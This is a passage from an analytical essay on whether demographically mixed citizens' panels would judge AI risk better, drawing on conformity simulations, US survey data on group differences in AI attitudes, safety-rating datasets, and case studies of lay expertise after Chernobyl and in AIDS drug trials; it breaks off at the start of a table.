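Even if Woolley and colleagues were right that a group's collective intelligence rises with its share of women, that would not show that a gender *mix* helps, because the best group would be all female. The proposed explanation is skill at reading emotions, which organisers could test for directly. That skill might help a panel use its members' knowledge, but it wouldn't give the panel a new way to think about AI.

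### A simulation of trust and conformity

Simulations can fully separate demographic from cognitive differences, which experiments with people can't do. Steel and colleagues proposed adding social groups to models in which simulated agents learn from each other, and a later model includes them.

As in Wu's model, agents try to find the better of two options and share their results. Here they belong to two groups but have the same abilities, and the researchers assign their initial beliefs at random. Agents in both groups think the same way, except that they give less weight to results from the other group.

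Suppose an agent estimates that option A works half the time, based on the equivalent of two successes in four trials. It thinks option B works 30 percent of the time. Somebody from the other group then reports that A worked only twice in ten trials. If the agent trusts this report completely, its estimate for A becomes

(2 + 2) / (4 + 10) = 29 percent,

so it switches to B. If it gives the report half weight, the estimate becomes

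(2 + 1) / (4 + 5) = 33 percent,

and it keeps testing A. If A is really the better option and the ten trials were unlucky, the less trusting agent is more likely to find out.

In the simulation, groups were most likely to settle on the better option when their two subgroups moderately distrusted each other. Complete trust was worse, because one agent's misleading result could put everyone off the better option. Almost complete distrust was worse still, because the subgroups stopped learning from each other. Distrust was most useful when everyone was in contact with everyone else and the subgroups were about equal in size.

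In a second version of the simulation, agents gave weight both to choosing the better option and to doing what others in their own group did. The presence of the other group weakened this pressure to conform.

To see how, suppose an agent gives its own estimates 95 percent of the weight and an option's popularity 5 percent. It thinks A works 52 percent of the time and B 50 percent. It belongs to a set of ten agents, in which it has chosen A and the nine others have chosen B. If all ten are from the same group, the scores are

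A: 0.95 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.499
B: 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.520,

and the agent abandons the option it thinks is better. If five of the ten are from another group, only four of the agents choosing B put any pressure on it. The score for B falls to 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.495, so the agent sticks with A, and everyone continues to see results from it.

Mixed groups did better in the simulation as long as the pressure to conform was weak. When it was strong, uniform groups did better, because each half of a mixed group conformed to its own side and the two halves never agreed.

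The simulation shows that a demographic mix can improve a group's judgment even when step 2 is false. We can't use it to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how much real panel members distrust each other or how strongly they feel pressure to conform. The simulation also assumes that all members are equally competent, so discounting an outsider's evidence is always a mistake in it, though one with a useful side effect. On a real panel, members may discount evidence from the only person who knows the answer.

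*Talk Less to Strangers*, another simulation study, argues that groups can decide better if people talk more to those who resemble them, because a bad early answer then spreads more slowly. But it also cites research in which this habit cut members of very diverse groups off from valuable information. A panel could try to slow the spread of bad answers and still share information widely by starting in small groups and bringing everyone together later.

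### Which conditions would a citizens' panel meet?

Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy (2021) argue in *The Diversity Gap* that researchers have often looked for the benefits of diversity in the wrong tasks. They expect cognitive diversity to help most with complex, creative problems that have several stages, especially at the stages where people define the problem and come up with possible explanations.

The NOMIS Foundation's *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (2021), a summary of their paper, contrasts this with pub quizzes, logic puzzles and yes-or-no political forecasts. There, a varied group is more likely to include someone who knows the answer, but discussion can be slow, mislead people or make them overconfident. "Will the pound fall to one euro by January?" is one such question. "How will Brexit affect the economy?" is much more open, because people first have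 to decide which effects to look at.

This is plausible, but the workplace evidence doesn't yet confirm it. Wallrich and colleagues found no significant difference between tasks that called for many ideas and those that called for one best idea. They could classify only 268 of their effects this way, so they might have missed a difference. In addition, Sulik and colleagues are writing about cognitive diversity, which demographically mixed groups may or may not have.

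The table applies their argument, and the other evidence on groups, to a panel of ordinary citizens that meets to discuss AI risk.

| Condition | Favours a benefit | Cancels it | Would a citizens' panel on AI meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of question | Open-ended | Well defined, with one right answer | Yes, if it chooses which risks to examine; no, if it forecasts dates |
| Relevant knowledge | Demographic traits go with knowledge the task needs | They don't | Sometimes, on how AI affects people's lives; rarely, on safeguards |
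| Balance | Groups of similar size | One or two outsiders | Yes for gender and age; hard for small minorities |
| Overlapping differences | Traits cut across each other | Gender, race and occupation all divide the panel in the same place | Depends on who is chosen |
| Authority | Members share it | A few people dominate | Probably among the citizens; less so between citizens and experts |
| Trust and conformity | People listen but still check | Blind trust, hostility or strong pressure to agree | Unknown, and partly up to the organisers |

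The condition about knowledge has some support from workplace research. The review *Harnessing demographic differences in organizations* concludes that demographic differences are associated with better performance when they come with knowledge relevant to the task and when there is a clear need for innovation. A panel discussing AI in disability benefits would probably meet the knowledge condition if some of its members had claimed those benefits, but the same panel probably wouldn't meet it when judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

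The balance condition is a problem for panels that try to mirror the population. If a minority makes up 4 percent of a country, a representative panel of 50 will include two of its members. Those two may bring useful knowledge, but they can do little to reduce the pressure to conform among the other 48. If they sit at different tables, each will also be the only minority member there.

Organisers have the most control over the type of question. They often bring the public in late, to comment on a plan or choose between options that experts have already written. If Sulik and colleagues are right, a varied panel would contribute more at an earlier stage, when somebody is deciding which harms a company should test for and whose complaints count as evidence of harm.

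## Do demographic groups judge AI risk differently?

Surveys regularly find that some demographic groups worry more about AI than others. Most of the gaps are small, and views vary much more within each group than between group averages.

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults how AI would affect society over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The table gives their answers in percent.

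| Group | Negative | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 40 | 16 | 31 | 13 |
| Men | 36 | 22 | 30 | 12 |
| Women | 43 | 11 | 31 | 15 |
| White | 43 | 15 | 30 | 12 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 18 | 29 | 18 |
| Black | 35 | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 24 | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Aged 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 30 | 8 |
| Aged 30–49 | 39 | 17 | 32 | 12 |
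| Aged 50–64 | 38 | 18 | 31 | 12 |
| Aged 65 and over | 35 | 15 | 29 | 21 |
| Lower income | 40 | 14 | 27 | 19 |
| Middle income | 42 | 16 | 31 | 11 |
| Upper income | 33 | 23 | 36 | 8 |

Asian adults were the only group in which more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. Women were half as likely as men to expect a positive impact, but only 7 points more likely to expect a negative one.

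### How much of the disagreement is between groups?

Gender explains about 0.5 percent of the variance in whether people expect a negative impact, assuming half of them are women. If everyone who expects a negative impact scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, the averages for the two genders are 0.43 and 0.36, and the overall average is 0.395. The variance of these scores is the average times one minus the average, or 0.395 × 0.605 = 0.239. Each gender's average is 0.035 away from the overall average, so gender contributes 0.035² = 0.0012 to the variance, and 0.0012 / 0.239 = 0.005.

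The other 99.5 percent is disagreement among women and among men. On this question, a panel of only women would have a variance of 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245, slightly more than a mixed panel. A panel of only men would have a variance of 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.230, or 96 percent of the mixed panel's. Twelve randomly chosen women would include about five who expect a negative impact, and twelve randomly chosen men about four.

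Other comparisons give somewhat larger figures. Gender explains 2.2 percent of the variance in whether people expect a *positive* impact. On a panel split evenly between White and Asian adults, race would explain about 4 percent of the variance in negative answers, the largest share in the table for any two groups of the same kind.

One multiple-choice question can't show people's reasons, though. A woman who expects AI to damage children's friendships and a man who expects it to take his job would both answer "negative". Men and women could therefore differ more in why they worry about AI than in whether they do.

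Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, published on the website Clearer Thinking, reports an October 2025 survey that asked 403 people in the US how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, from scams to autonomous weapons. Twelve traits, including age, gender, education, class, income, religiosity and politics, together explained 8 percent of the variance in people's average concern. Twelve irrelevant traits would explain about 3 percent by chance in a sample of this size, so the true figure is probably closer to 5 percent. Only being a woman and being spiritual had clear effects. Race wasn't among the traits.

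Traits weakly predicted a few specific worries. More conservative participants were less concerned about AI increasing inequality, and politics explained about 5 percent of the variance in that concern. Women were more concerned about autonomous weapons, and gender explained about 3 percent of the variance in that concern.

Gender is the most consistent demographic predictor in this research. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults about their concerns about AI, their support for developing it, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and its likely effects on areas such as jobs and healthcare. Women were more negative on all four measures. No other demographic trait predicted all four, and being White predicted none.

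### Why is the gender gap wider among experts?

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts. In 2024, Pew asked both groups how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years, a question close to the one in the 2026 survey. The last column of the table assumes equal numbers of men and women.

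| | Men expecting a positive impact | Women expecting a positive impact | Gap | Variance gender explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 22% | 12% | 10 points | 1.8% |
| Experts | 63% | 36% | 27 points | 7.3% |

The gap between men and women is wider among experts partly because so few members of the public are optimistic, which limits how large the public's gap can be in percentage points. Men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be optimistic in both surveys. But the gap among experts is still wider when measured in odds, the number of optimists for each person who isn't one. Men's odds were three times women's among experts and twice women's among the public.

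The experts' fields may explain some of the remaining gap between men and women. Pew found the experts through 21 conferences on subjects ranging from research and development to business, identity and ethics. If a larger share of the women than of the men came from ethics conferences, some of the gap would be due to field rather than gender.

Where experts work also matters, but it probably can't explain the whole gap. Experts at universities were 21 points more likely than those at private companies to lack confidence in how companies develop AI. If optimism about AI also differed by 21 points between these workplaces, that would explain at most 21 points of the 27-point gap between men and women, even if every man worked for a company and every woman for a university.

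Women who work in AI may also have experiences that make them less optimistic. Among the experts, 75 percent said people who design AI take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44 percent said this about women's. A woman who has watched colleagues ignore her objections to a product has a reason for pessimism that most women outside the field lack. This would be an example of step 2 working through experience, but we can't tell from Pew's figures how often it happens.

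Technical training itself doesn't seem to widen the gender gap in views of AI risk. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 students, most of them in computing or data science programmes at one US university. Their paper, *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, reports that technical education narrowed gender differences in awareness of AI's risks, although men remained more willing to adopt AI. The sample is small, and because students were surveyed only once, the study can't rule out that the men and women who chose technical courses were already more alike in their awareness.

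Whatever the cause, adding women to a panel of AI experts would probably change its range of opinion more than adding women to a panel of ordinary citizens. Adding ordinary citizens to the expert panel would change it even more. Overall, 56 percent of experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive impact, so on a panel with equal numbers of each, being an expert would explain about 16 percent of the variance in that expectation. Even among women experts, 36 percent expected a positive impact, compared with 22 percent of men in the general public.

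### Larger gaps and changing gaps

Some recent research reports much wider gender gaps, but in AI use rather than in judgments of its risk. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed two UK surveys from 2023 and 2024 with 9,172 respondents. Overall, 20.9 percent of men and 15.5 percent of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. Among people who thought AI threatened mental health and said they understood AI well, the gap was 45.7 percentage points.

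The 45.7-point gap is the largest among many combinations of traits, and comparing many small groups tends to produce a few extreme results by chance. Stephany and Duszynski left out combinations with fewer than 50 people. In a group of 50, half men and half women, the margin of error for a gap like this would be about 25 points either way. The gap may therefore be real but much smaller.

If this finding is real, it suggests that women who think AI is bad for mental health may avoid using it, while men who share this worry may use it anyway. This is closer to a difference in how people reason than in how worried they are, although men might have jobs or friends that give them more reason to use AI.

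Differences between age groups can reverse within a few years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in 2023, 30 percent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40 percent of all adults. By 2026, the figures were 47 percent and 39 percent, respectively.

Most people who were under 30 in 2026 were also under 30 in 2023, and they are unlikely to have changed how they reason in three years. Events more plausibly explain why young adults became more pessimistic about AI. Between 2025 and 2026 alone, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent. Adding young people to a panel would have brought in more optimists in 2023 but more pessimists in 2026.

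### Worry is not a heuristic

Two people can use the same rule to judge AI and end up with different levels of worry. One may have lost work to a chatbot while the other has a secure job. They may also disagree about how bad a given outcome would be, or one may be less willing to take risks. Two people can also be equally worried for different reasons.

Suppose two people both think AI has a 60 percent chance of raising their income by $10,000 and a 40 percent chance of cutting it by $10,000, for an average gain of $2,000. One likes these odds and the other doesn't, so the second would report more worry in a survey. But they have the same predictive model, so a panel that wants to forecast AI's effect on incomes gains nothing by including both. If the panel is instead deciding whether to take the gamble, their different attitudes to the odds matter a lot.

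Attitudes to risk seem to explain some of the gender gap. In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked nearly 3,000 people in the US and Canada whether the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits. Men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87 on a ten-point scale, according to NDTV. The researchers also asked about lotteries to find out who was willing to gamble. Men and women who were willing to gamble saw similar risk in AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. There was a clear gender gap only among people who avoided the gamble.

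Northeastern University (2026), where Magistro works, adds that women were more sceptical of AI at work only when its economic effects were uncertain. If women were generally more pessimistic about what AI does, they should also have been more sceptical when the effects were known. The result fits better with a difference in how men and women feel about uncertainty.

Risk aversion can't be the whole explanation, because women who avoided the gamble still saw more risk in AI than men who avoided it. Borwein and colleagues also point to exposure, since women may be more likely to lose out if AI disrupts their work. Women in exposed jobs might know things about AI's effects that others don't, which would help a panel, or they might know the same things as everyone else and have more to lose.

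Some survey questions come closer to measuring heuristics. Palm and colleagues asked whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. People who believe this have a rule for judging a new technology before they know much about it. Those who agreed more strongly by two points on a seven-point scale were 0.44 points more concerned about AI, also out of seven. That is larger than the 0.27-point difference between women and men with similar attitudes.

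Yu and colleagues' survey of students shows that worrying about a risk is also different from noticing it. The researchers asked students how concerned they were about named risks, such as bias. They then described uses of AI, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, without naming any risk. Students specialising in AI were more concerned than other students about the named risks but saw less risk in the descriptions. If the survey had asked only about named risks, they would have seemed the most cautious people to put on a panel.

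### The white male effect

Research on other hazards has found that demographic groups judge risk differently. In 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of about 1,500 Americans on environmental and health risks. White men rated these risks lower than white women did, and lower than men and women of other races did. Researchers call this the *white male effect*.

The difference came mostly from about 30 percent of white men, who rated the risks as very low. The other white men's ratings were much closer to everybody else's. Compared with other people, the 30 percent had more education and higher incomes, were more conservative, and trusted experts and authorities more.

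Flynn and colleagues doubted that biology could explain the pattern, because non-white men and women gave similar ratings. They suggested that white men see less risk because they have more control over dangerous technologies and benefit more from them. On this explanation, people with less power see more risk partly because they face more of it, so they may have experience that a panel of white men lacks. This would support step 2.

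Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2007, based on a survey of about 1,800 Americans. They traced the effect to white men who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation. They argued that people dismiss a risk when taking it seriously would threaten activities that give them status in their group. For example, a man whose standing depends on running a factory has a motive to doubt that its smoke is dangerous.

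If Kahan and colleagues are right, different groups have different biases, and mixing them makes an estimate more accurate only if some overestimate the risk and others underestimate it. Selecting panelists by outlook would also make more sense than selecting them by race and gender, because a panel could include several white men and still have none from the subgroup that produced the effect.

For AI, only the gender half of the white male effect shows up consistently. In the 2026 Pew survey, White adults were *more* likely than Black, Hispanic or Asian adults to expect a negative impact on society. Some of this is because more Black and Hispanic adults said they weren't sure. But if we leave those people out, 49 percent of White adults and 43 percent of Black adults expected a negative impact, so the order stays the same. (The published breakdown doesn't separate White men from White women,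 so it can't directly test whether White men are unusual.)

The political half doesn't fit well either. Castelo and Ward, in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI, the opposite of what Flynn and colleagues' survey would suggest. Men did see less risk than women in both uses, and in AI in general.

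### Grouping people by what they worry about

Researchers can group people by their answers first and then check the demographics of each group. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) did this with 5,255 US adults' answers to nine questions from Pew's 2024 survey. Six questions asked how concerned people were about particular harms, and three asked about excitement, trust and regulation. The researchers used a statistical model to find four groups whose members tended to give similar answers.

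| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed levels of concern, most excitement and trust |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about each harm |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about each harm |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about each harm |

Demographics and politics barely predicted which group someone belonged to. The model that used them had a pseudo-R² of 0.025. This measure is similar to the share of variance explained and runs from 0, for a model that predicts nothing, towards 1. Gender had the clearest effect. Men's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than a Concerned Pragmatist were about twice women's, which would put roughly 14 percent of men and 7 percent of women in the AI Ambivalent group, the least worried one. Recruiting more men to a panel to hear from this group would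 therefore mostly add men who don't belong to it.

Black adults had higher odds than White adults of being in Extreme Alarm, while Hispanic adults had higher odds of being AI Ambivalent. The result for Black adults looks more like the white male effect than the 2026 figures do, perhaps because Rafe and colleagues asked about specific harms such as biased decisions and misuse of personal data. Whether Black adults appear more worried than White adults may depend on whether survey questions are about these harms or about society as a whole.

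Rafe and colleagues connect their groups to the *cultural theory of risk*, which Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky proposed in 1982. It holds that people judge many dangers through the same worldview. In support of this, people in the Extreme Alarm group also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and other local road dangers as bigger problems than the other groups did. If a worldview like this shapes how people judge many risks, it is a better candidate for a way of thinking than a single answer about AI is.

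But the groups may partly reflect how people fill in surveys. Three of the four groups differ mainly in whether their members chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" for every harm. Someone who picks the strongest answer will seem alarmed about both AI and driving, whatever their worldview. The differences over driving were small, at most about a quarter of a point on a three-point scale.

The survey also asked whether AI would drive better or worse than people. Moderate Skeptics had the lowest opinion of AI drivers, even though the Extreme Alarm group was far more concerned about AI. So a person's general concern about AI is a poor guide to their prediction about a particular system.

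### When people judge the same AI output

People who answer a general question about AI may be thinking of different things. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing everyone the same AI output and asking whether it is safe. If demographic groups use different rules for judging AI, they should disagree about the same outputs.

The *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo and colleagues, is an influential collection of such judgments. It has more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, because many people rated each conversation on many points. In one part of the dataset, the raters came from the US and India. In the other, the researchers recorded the raters' race, gender and age.

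In the conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful, and raters judged whether its last reply was unsafe for any reason. *SimBench* (2025) reprints an example in which someone tells the chatbot that they are fine, and it answers that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Some people might find this reply considerate, while others might find it cold towards someone who could be in distress.

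Rastogi and colleagues made a similar dataset of AI-generated images, called DIVE. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), they report that if you pick a Black rater and a White rater at random, the Black rater has a 57 percent chance of giving the higher harm score. If the groups did not differ, that chance would be 50 percent. If the scores followed a bell curve, race would explain about 1.5 percent of the variance on a panel with equal numbers of Black and White raters.

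When the researchers asked how harmful *other people* would find the image, the figure fell to 53 percent, which corresponds to about 0.3 percent of the variance. So Black and White raters differed more in their own reactions than in their predictions of others' reactions. A panel's racial mix would therefore help less in predicting whether the public will object to an image than the difference in personal reactions suggests.

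### How much do raters' demographics explain?

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, put these results in perspective by analysing eight datasets with the same method. They modelled each rating as the sum of four parts:

**rating = overall average + effect of the item + effect of the rater + what is left over**

The item effect is how harmful people generally find that image or text. The rater effect is how strict that person generally is. Someone who scores every image one point above everyone else has a rater effect of 1. Saakyan and colleagues then added the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to see how much of the variation in strictness these traits explained. They did the same for raters' *cultural zone*, a group of countries with similar values in an international survey.

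| Dataset | What people rated | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIVE | AI images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot replies | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |
| D3 | Offensive text | 0.8% | 5.2% |
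| CREHate | Toxic text | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |

\* Not statistically significant.

On average, demographics explained 5.25 percent of the variation in strictness, so about 95 percent of the variation was among people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Adding cultural zone explained roughly another 5 percent. The largest figure in the table is 18.4 percent, for culture in CulturalFrames, but people from different cultures rated different images in that dataset, so the figure may partly reflect the images.

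These are shares of the differences in strictness between raters, which are only part of the total variance in ratings. If those differences made up 30 percent of the total, for example, demographics would explain 5.25 percent of that 30 percent, or about 1.6 percent of the total.

A difference in strictness is also of limited value. Suppose one rater flags 30 images out of 100 as unsafe, and another flags the same 30 and 20 more. A company could get the same result by asking the first rater to be stricter. If the second rater instead flags a different 30 images, each rater catches harms that the other missed. Agents A and B complemented each other in the same way in the Hong-Page model.

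People with the same average score can also respond differently to the evidence. One rater might give a mildly harmful image a 1 and a severely harmful one a 4, while another gives them a 2 and a 3. Both average 2.5, but the first distinguishes the images much more sharply. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes ways to measure this responsiveness to severity for each demographic group, which is closer to measuring a heuristic than comparing average scores is.

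Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that only one cultural group would judge unsafe. They sorted countries into four groups by whether their values were more traditional or secular, and whether they valued economic and physical security or self-expression more. In most of the datasets, roughly 10 percent of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one group. A company that left that group out would have marked those items as safe.

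Two of their examples show groups objecting to different things. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found a comment attacking the Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. When a comment praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality, 11 of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that put more weight on security. The secular, self-expressive raters were the more lenient group in the first case and the stricter one in the second, so a difference in strictness can't explain both results.

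It may explain many of the other items, though. In DIVE, DICES-990 and D3, about two thirds of the items came from the same group, raters from traditional countries that put more weight on security. If these raters are simply stricter, they will often be the only ones to flag a borderline item. Chance also contributes, because a group counted with as few as three ratings of an item. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the required confidence that only one group would object from 50 to 70 percent, the share of such items fell from about 10 percent to about 3 percent.

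Judging offensive content is also a task where identity should matter a great deal, because people's religion and sexuality affect which insults they notice and how much those insults hurt. Nobody in these eight datasets judged whether a safeguard would stop a hacker or how likely a catastrophe was, and there is less reason to expect religion or sexuality to affect those judgments.

### Do combined categories show more?

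Looking at one trait at a time could hide larger differences. Young women in Mexico might judge AI differently from both young men in Mexico and young women in Japan, even if gender, age and country each make little difference on their own. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether the effects of age, gender and ethnicity varied between cultural zones. They found clear evidence of this in only one of the eight datasets, D3.

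D3 had by far the most ratings and was the only dataset whose organisers had balanced age and gender within each zone. The others may have been too small or too uneven for such effects to show up. Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, so even DIVE, with 636 raters, would have only about 21 people in each if they were spread evenly. Saakyan and colleagues tested only combinations that included culture, so their results don't rule out effects of, say, race and gender together within one country.

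Even if each of the 30 combinations did bring a different way of judging AI, a panel of 12 would have room for fewer than half of them.

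## Which ways of judging could lay citizens bring to AI risk?

Lay citizens disagree with AI experts about AI more than demographic groups within the public disagree with each other. But the public's different view could come from ignorance as easily as from insight. Lay citizens can improve a panel's judgments only if they bring something that the experts lack and that is relevant to the panel's question.

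There are four plausible candidates:

- **Knowledge of how a system behaves in use.** A nurse may know that ward staff dismiss an alert without reading it because it appears forty times a shift. This helps with technical questions when a safeguard depends on what people do.
- **Knowledge of how institutions treat people with little power.** Someone who has appealed against an automated benefits decision may know whether anybody reads the appeals. This helps with institutional questions.
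- **Rules for judging people and organisations from their conduct.** "Don't rely on someone who never admits a mistake" is such a rule. This also helps with institutional questions.
- **A sense of which harms matter.** A teacher may care more about pupils who stop writing for themselves than about a chatbot that swears. This helps with evaluative questions.

No one can tell from any of these how likely an AI catastrophe is, though the first might improve smaller forecasts, such as whether hospital staff will keep using a new system. Two detailed studies of disputes from the 1980s, neither about AI, give examples of such knowledge and show how much it can correct.

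### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists said the caesium would have no effects. In June, the government banned Cumbrian farmers from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and the scientists said the ban would last three weeks. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Brian Wynne draws on interviews with the farmers to describe what went wrong.

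The three weeks came from a simple calculation, which Anne Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains. Lambs excrete about half of the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. Officials had measured 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram in some Cumbrian lamb, and the limit was 1,000. If a lamb at that level took in no more caesium, three weeks would bring it down to

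1,500 × 0.5^(21/12) = 446.

But the lambs did take in more caesium. The scientists had expected the soil to bind it, as the clay soils they had studied did. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. The grass absorbed it, the lambs ate the grass, and the levels in the lambs stayed high. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

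The scientists, not the farmers, found this mistake over the next two years, while trying to work out why the levels weren't falling. Some ecologists told Wynne they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government at the time. If so, listening to another kind of specialist would have improved the forecast more than listening to a farmer.

Officials advised the farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. The farmers knew from their farming experience that the valleys had so little grass that the lambs would strip it within days, which would also damage the next year's lamb crop. Some farmers who followed the advice lost compensation because they hadn't sold their lambs within the required period.

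The scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would help. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. So the farmers were right about a technical question that the scientists had got wrong, even though the farmers had no special knowledge of caesium chemistry.

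The farmers also judged the institutions. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear plant on the Cumbrian coast. A reactor there had burned for days in 1957, and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. The worst contamination after Chernobyl lay in a crescent close to the plant. When farmers asked the agriculture ministry for hilltop measurements taken before Chernobyl, it first sent data from after Chernobyl and then older data from the coast.

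The scientists said they could tell caesium from Chernobyl apart from caesium from Sellafield. The caesium came in two radioactive forms, one of which decays much faster. The ratio of the slower-decaying form to the faster one was about 2 to 1 in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about 10 to 1 in older material from Sellafield. They said this ruled out Sellafield as the source. Later they admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire at Sellafield.

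The farmers were therefore right to doubt the scientists' certainty, but those who thought that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong. Many farmers also believed both that the scientists had known the truth all along and that they were too arrogant to see how little they knew. Wynne thinks it is a mistake to expect consistency, because both beliefs expressed a threat to the farmers' identity as skilled specialists. But a panel judging an AI company would need to know whether the company was lying or overconfident, because better data can correct overconfidence but won't stop a company from lying.

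Relations improved when the two sides worked together. According to Nisbet, farmers helped the monitoring teams measure their sheep and discussed the results with them. Scientists from a local research institute, some of whom stayed on the farms for several days, were open about what they didn't know. The farmers came to trust that institute and the ministry's local officials, but still distrusted central government. In 1997 they took part in discussions that led to the rejection of several alternatives to testing the sheep, for reasons that included cost, environmental damage and concern for upland lamb's reputation as a natural product.

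Specialists did most of the work that ended the restrictions. Following new international guidance, they estimated the radiation dose to people who ate the lamb, rather than only measuring the caesium in the meat. The average dose was below 0.09 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1. Farmers discussed the findings at a workshop, and some in Wales worried that shoppers would misunderstand them.

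Officials could still overlook local knowledge fifteen years after Chernobyl. A Cumbrian quoted in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* recalls officials searching by helicopter in May for half a million sheep that weren't there. The officials were relying on a count from a previous June, when there are more sheep on the hills.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

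*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists in the United States changed the way researchers tested AIDS drugs. In the 1980s, most researchers wanted "clean" data, so they chose similar participants and often excluded people who were taking, or had taken, other medicines. This made it easier to tell whether the drug caused any difference in the results.

For the patients, however, a trial might be the only way to get a drug that could save their life or sight. Some patients lied to get in, and others secretly took additional medicines. Some trials offered such unattractive treatment that they couldn't recruit enough people. Terry Sutton, an activist at risk of going blind, couldn't join a trial because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. His roommate was putting off treatment to remain eligible for a better trial later.

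This can spoil a trial. Suppose that 60 percent of patients survive the year with a new drug and 40 percent without it. If 30 percent of the comparison group secretly take the drug, 46 percent of that group survive, and the drug's apparent benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 14. The researchers understood the statistics, but the activists knew how patients were behaving and why.

The activists' solution already existed within medicine. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which keep conditions as uniform as possible, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the messiness of ordinary treatment. John James, a former computer programmer who edited an AIDS treatment newsletter, explained the distinction to his readers. By siding with the pragmatic approach, the activists gained allies among doctors and statisticians.

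The activists also had to get researchers to listen. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. A virologist recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers would have been unacceptable even from a medical student, but said Harrington later became an important contributor. Protests of more than a thousand people also helped. Researchers also needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and the activists could influence whether they did. A citizens' panel has no comparable influence over an AI company.

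The activists won broader entry criteria, more varied participants and permission for participants to take other medicines. They also gained votes on the government committees that oversaw the research.

Most of the leading activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, like most of the researchers they argued with, so they would have added almost no diversity to a panel that measured it by race, class and gender. Their contribution came mainly from having the disease or being close to people who had it. Sexuality also mattered, because the gay movement had already fought doctors who treated homosexuality as an illness and had organisations ready to act.

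Demographics mattered more to the question of whom researchers should study. The activists argued that trials should include women, ethnic minorities and people who injected drugs, so that the results would apply to them. This is a good reason to test products, including AI products, on different groups of people, whether or not those groups think differently.

After learning the science, some leading activists moved closer to the fastidious view, and others accused them of losing touch with the patients they claimed to represent. Training can get lay people a hearing, but it can also weaken the different way of thinking that made them useful.

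### An inventory of lay rules

Wynne listed seven questions that lay people use to judge experts. These questions are heuristics in Page's sense. The last column of the table shows how someone might apply them to AI.

| Question | In Cumbria | For an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
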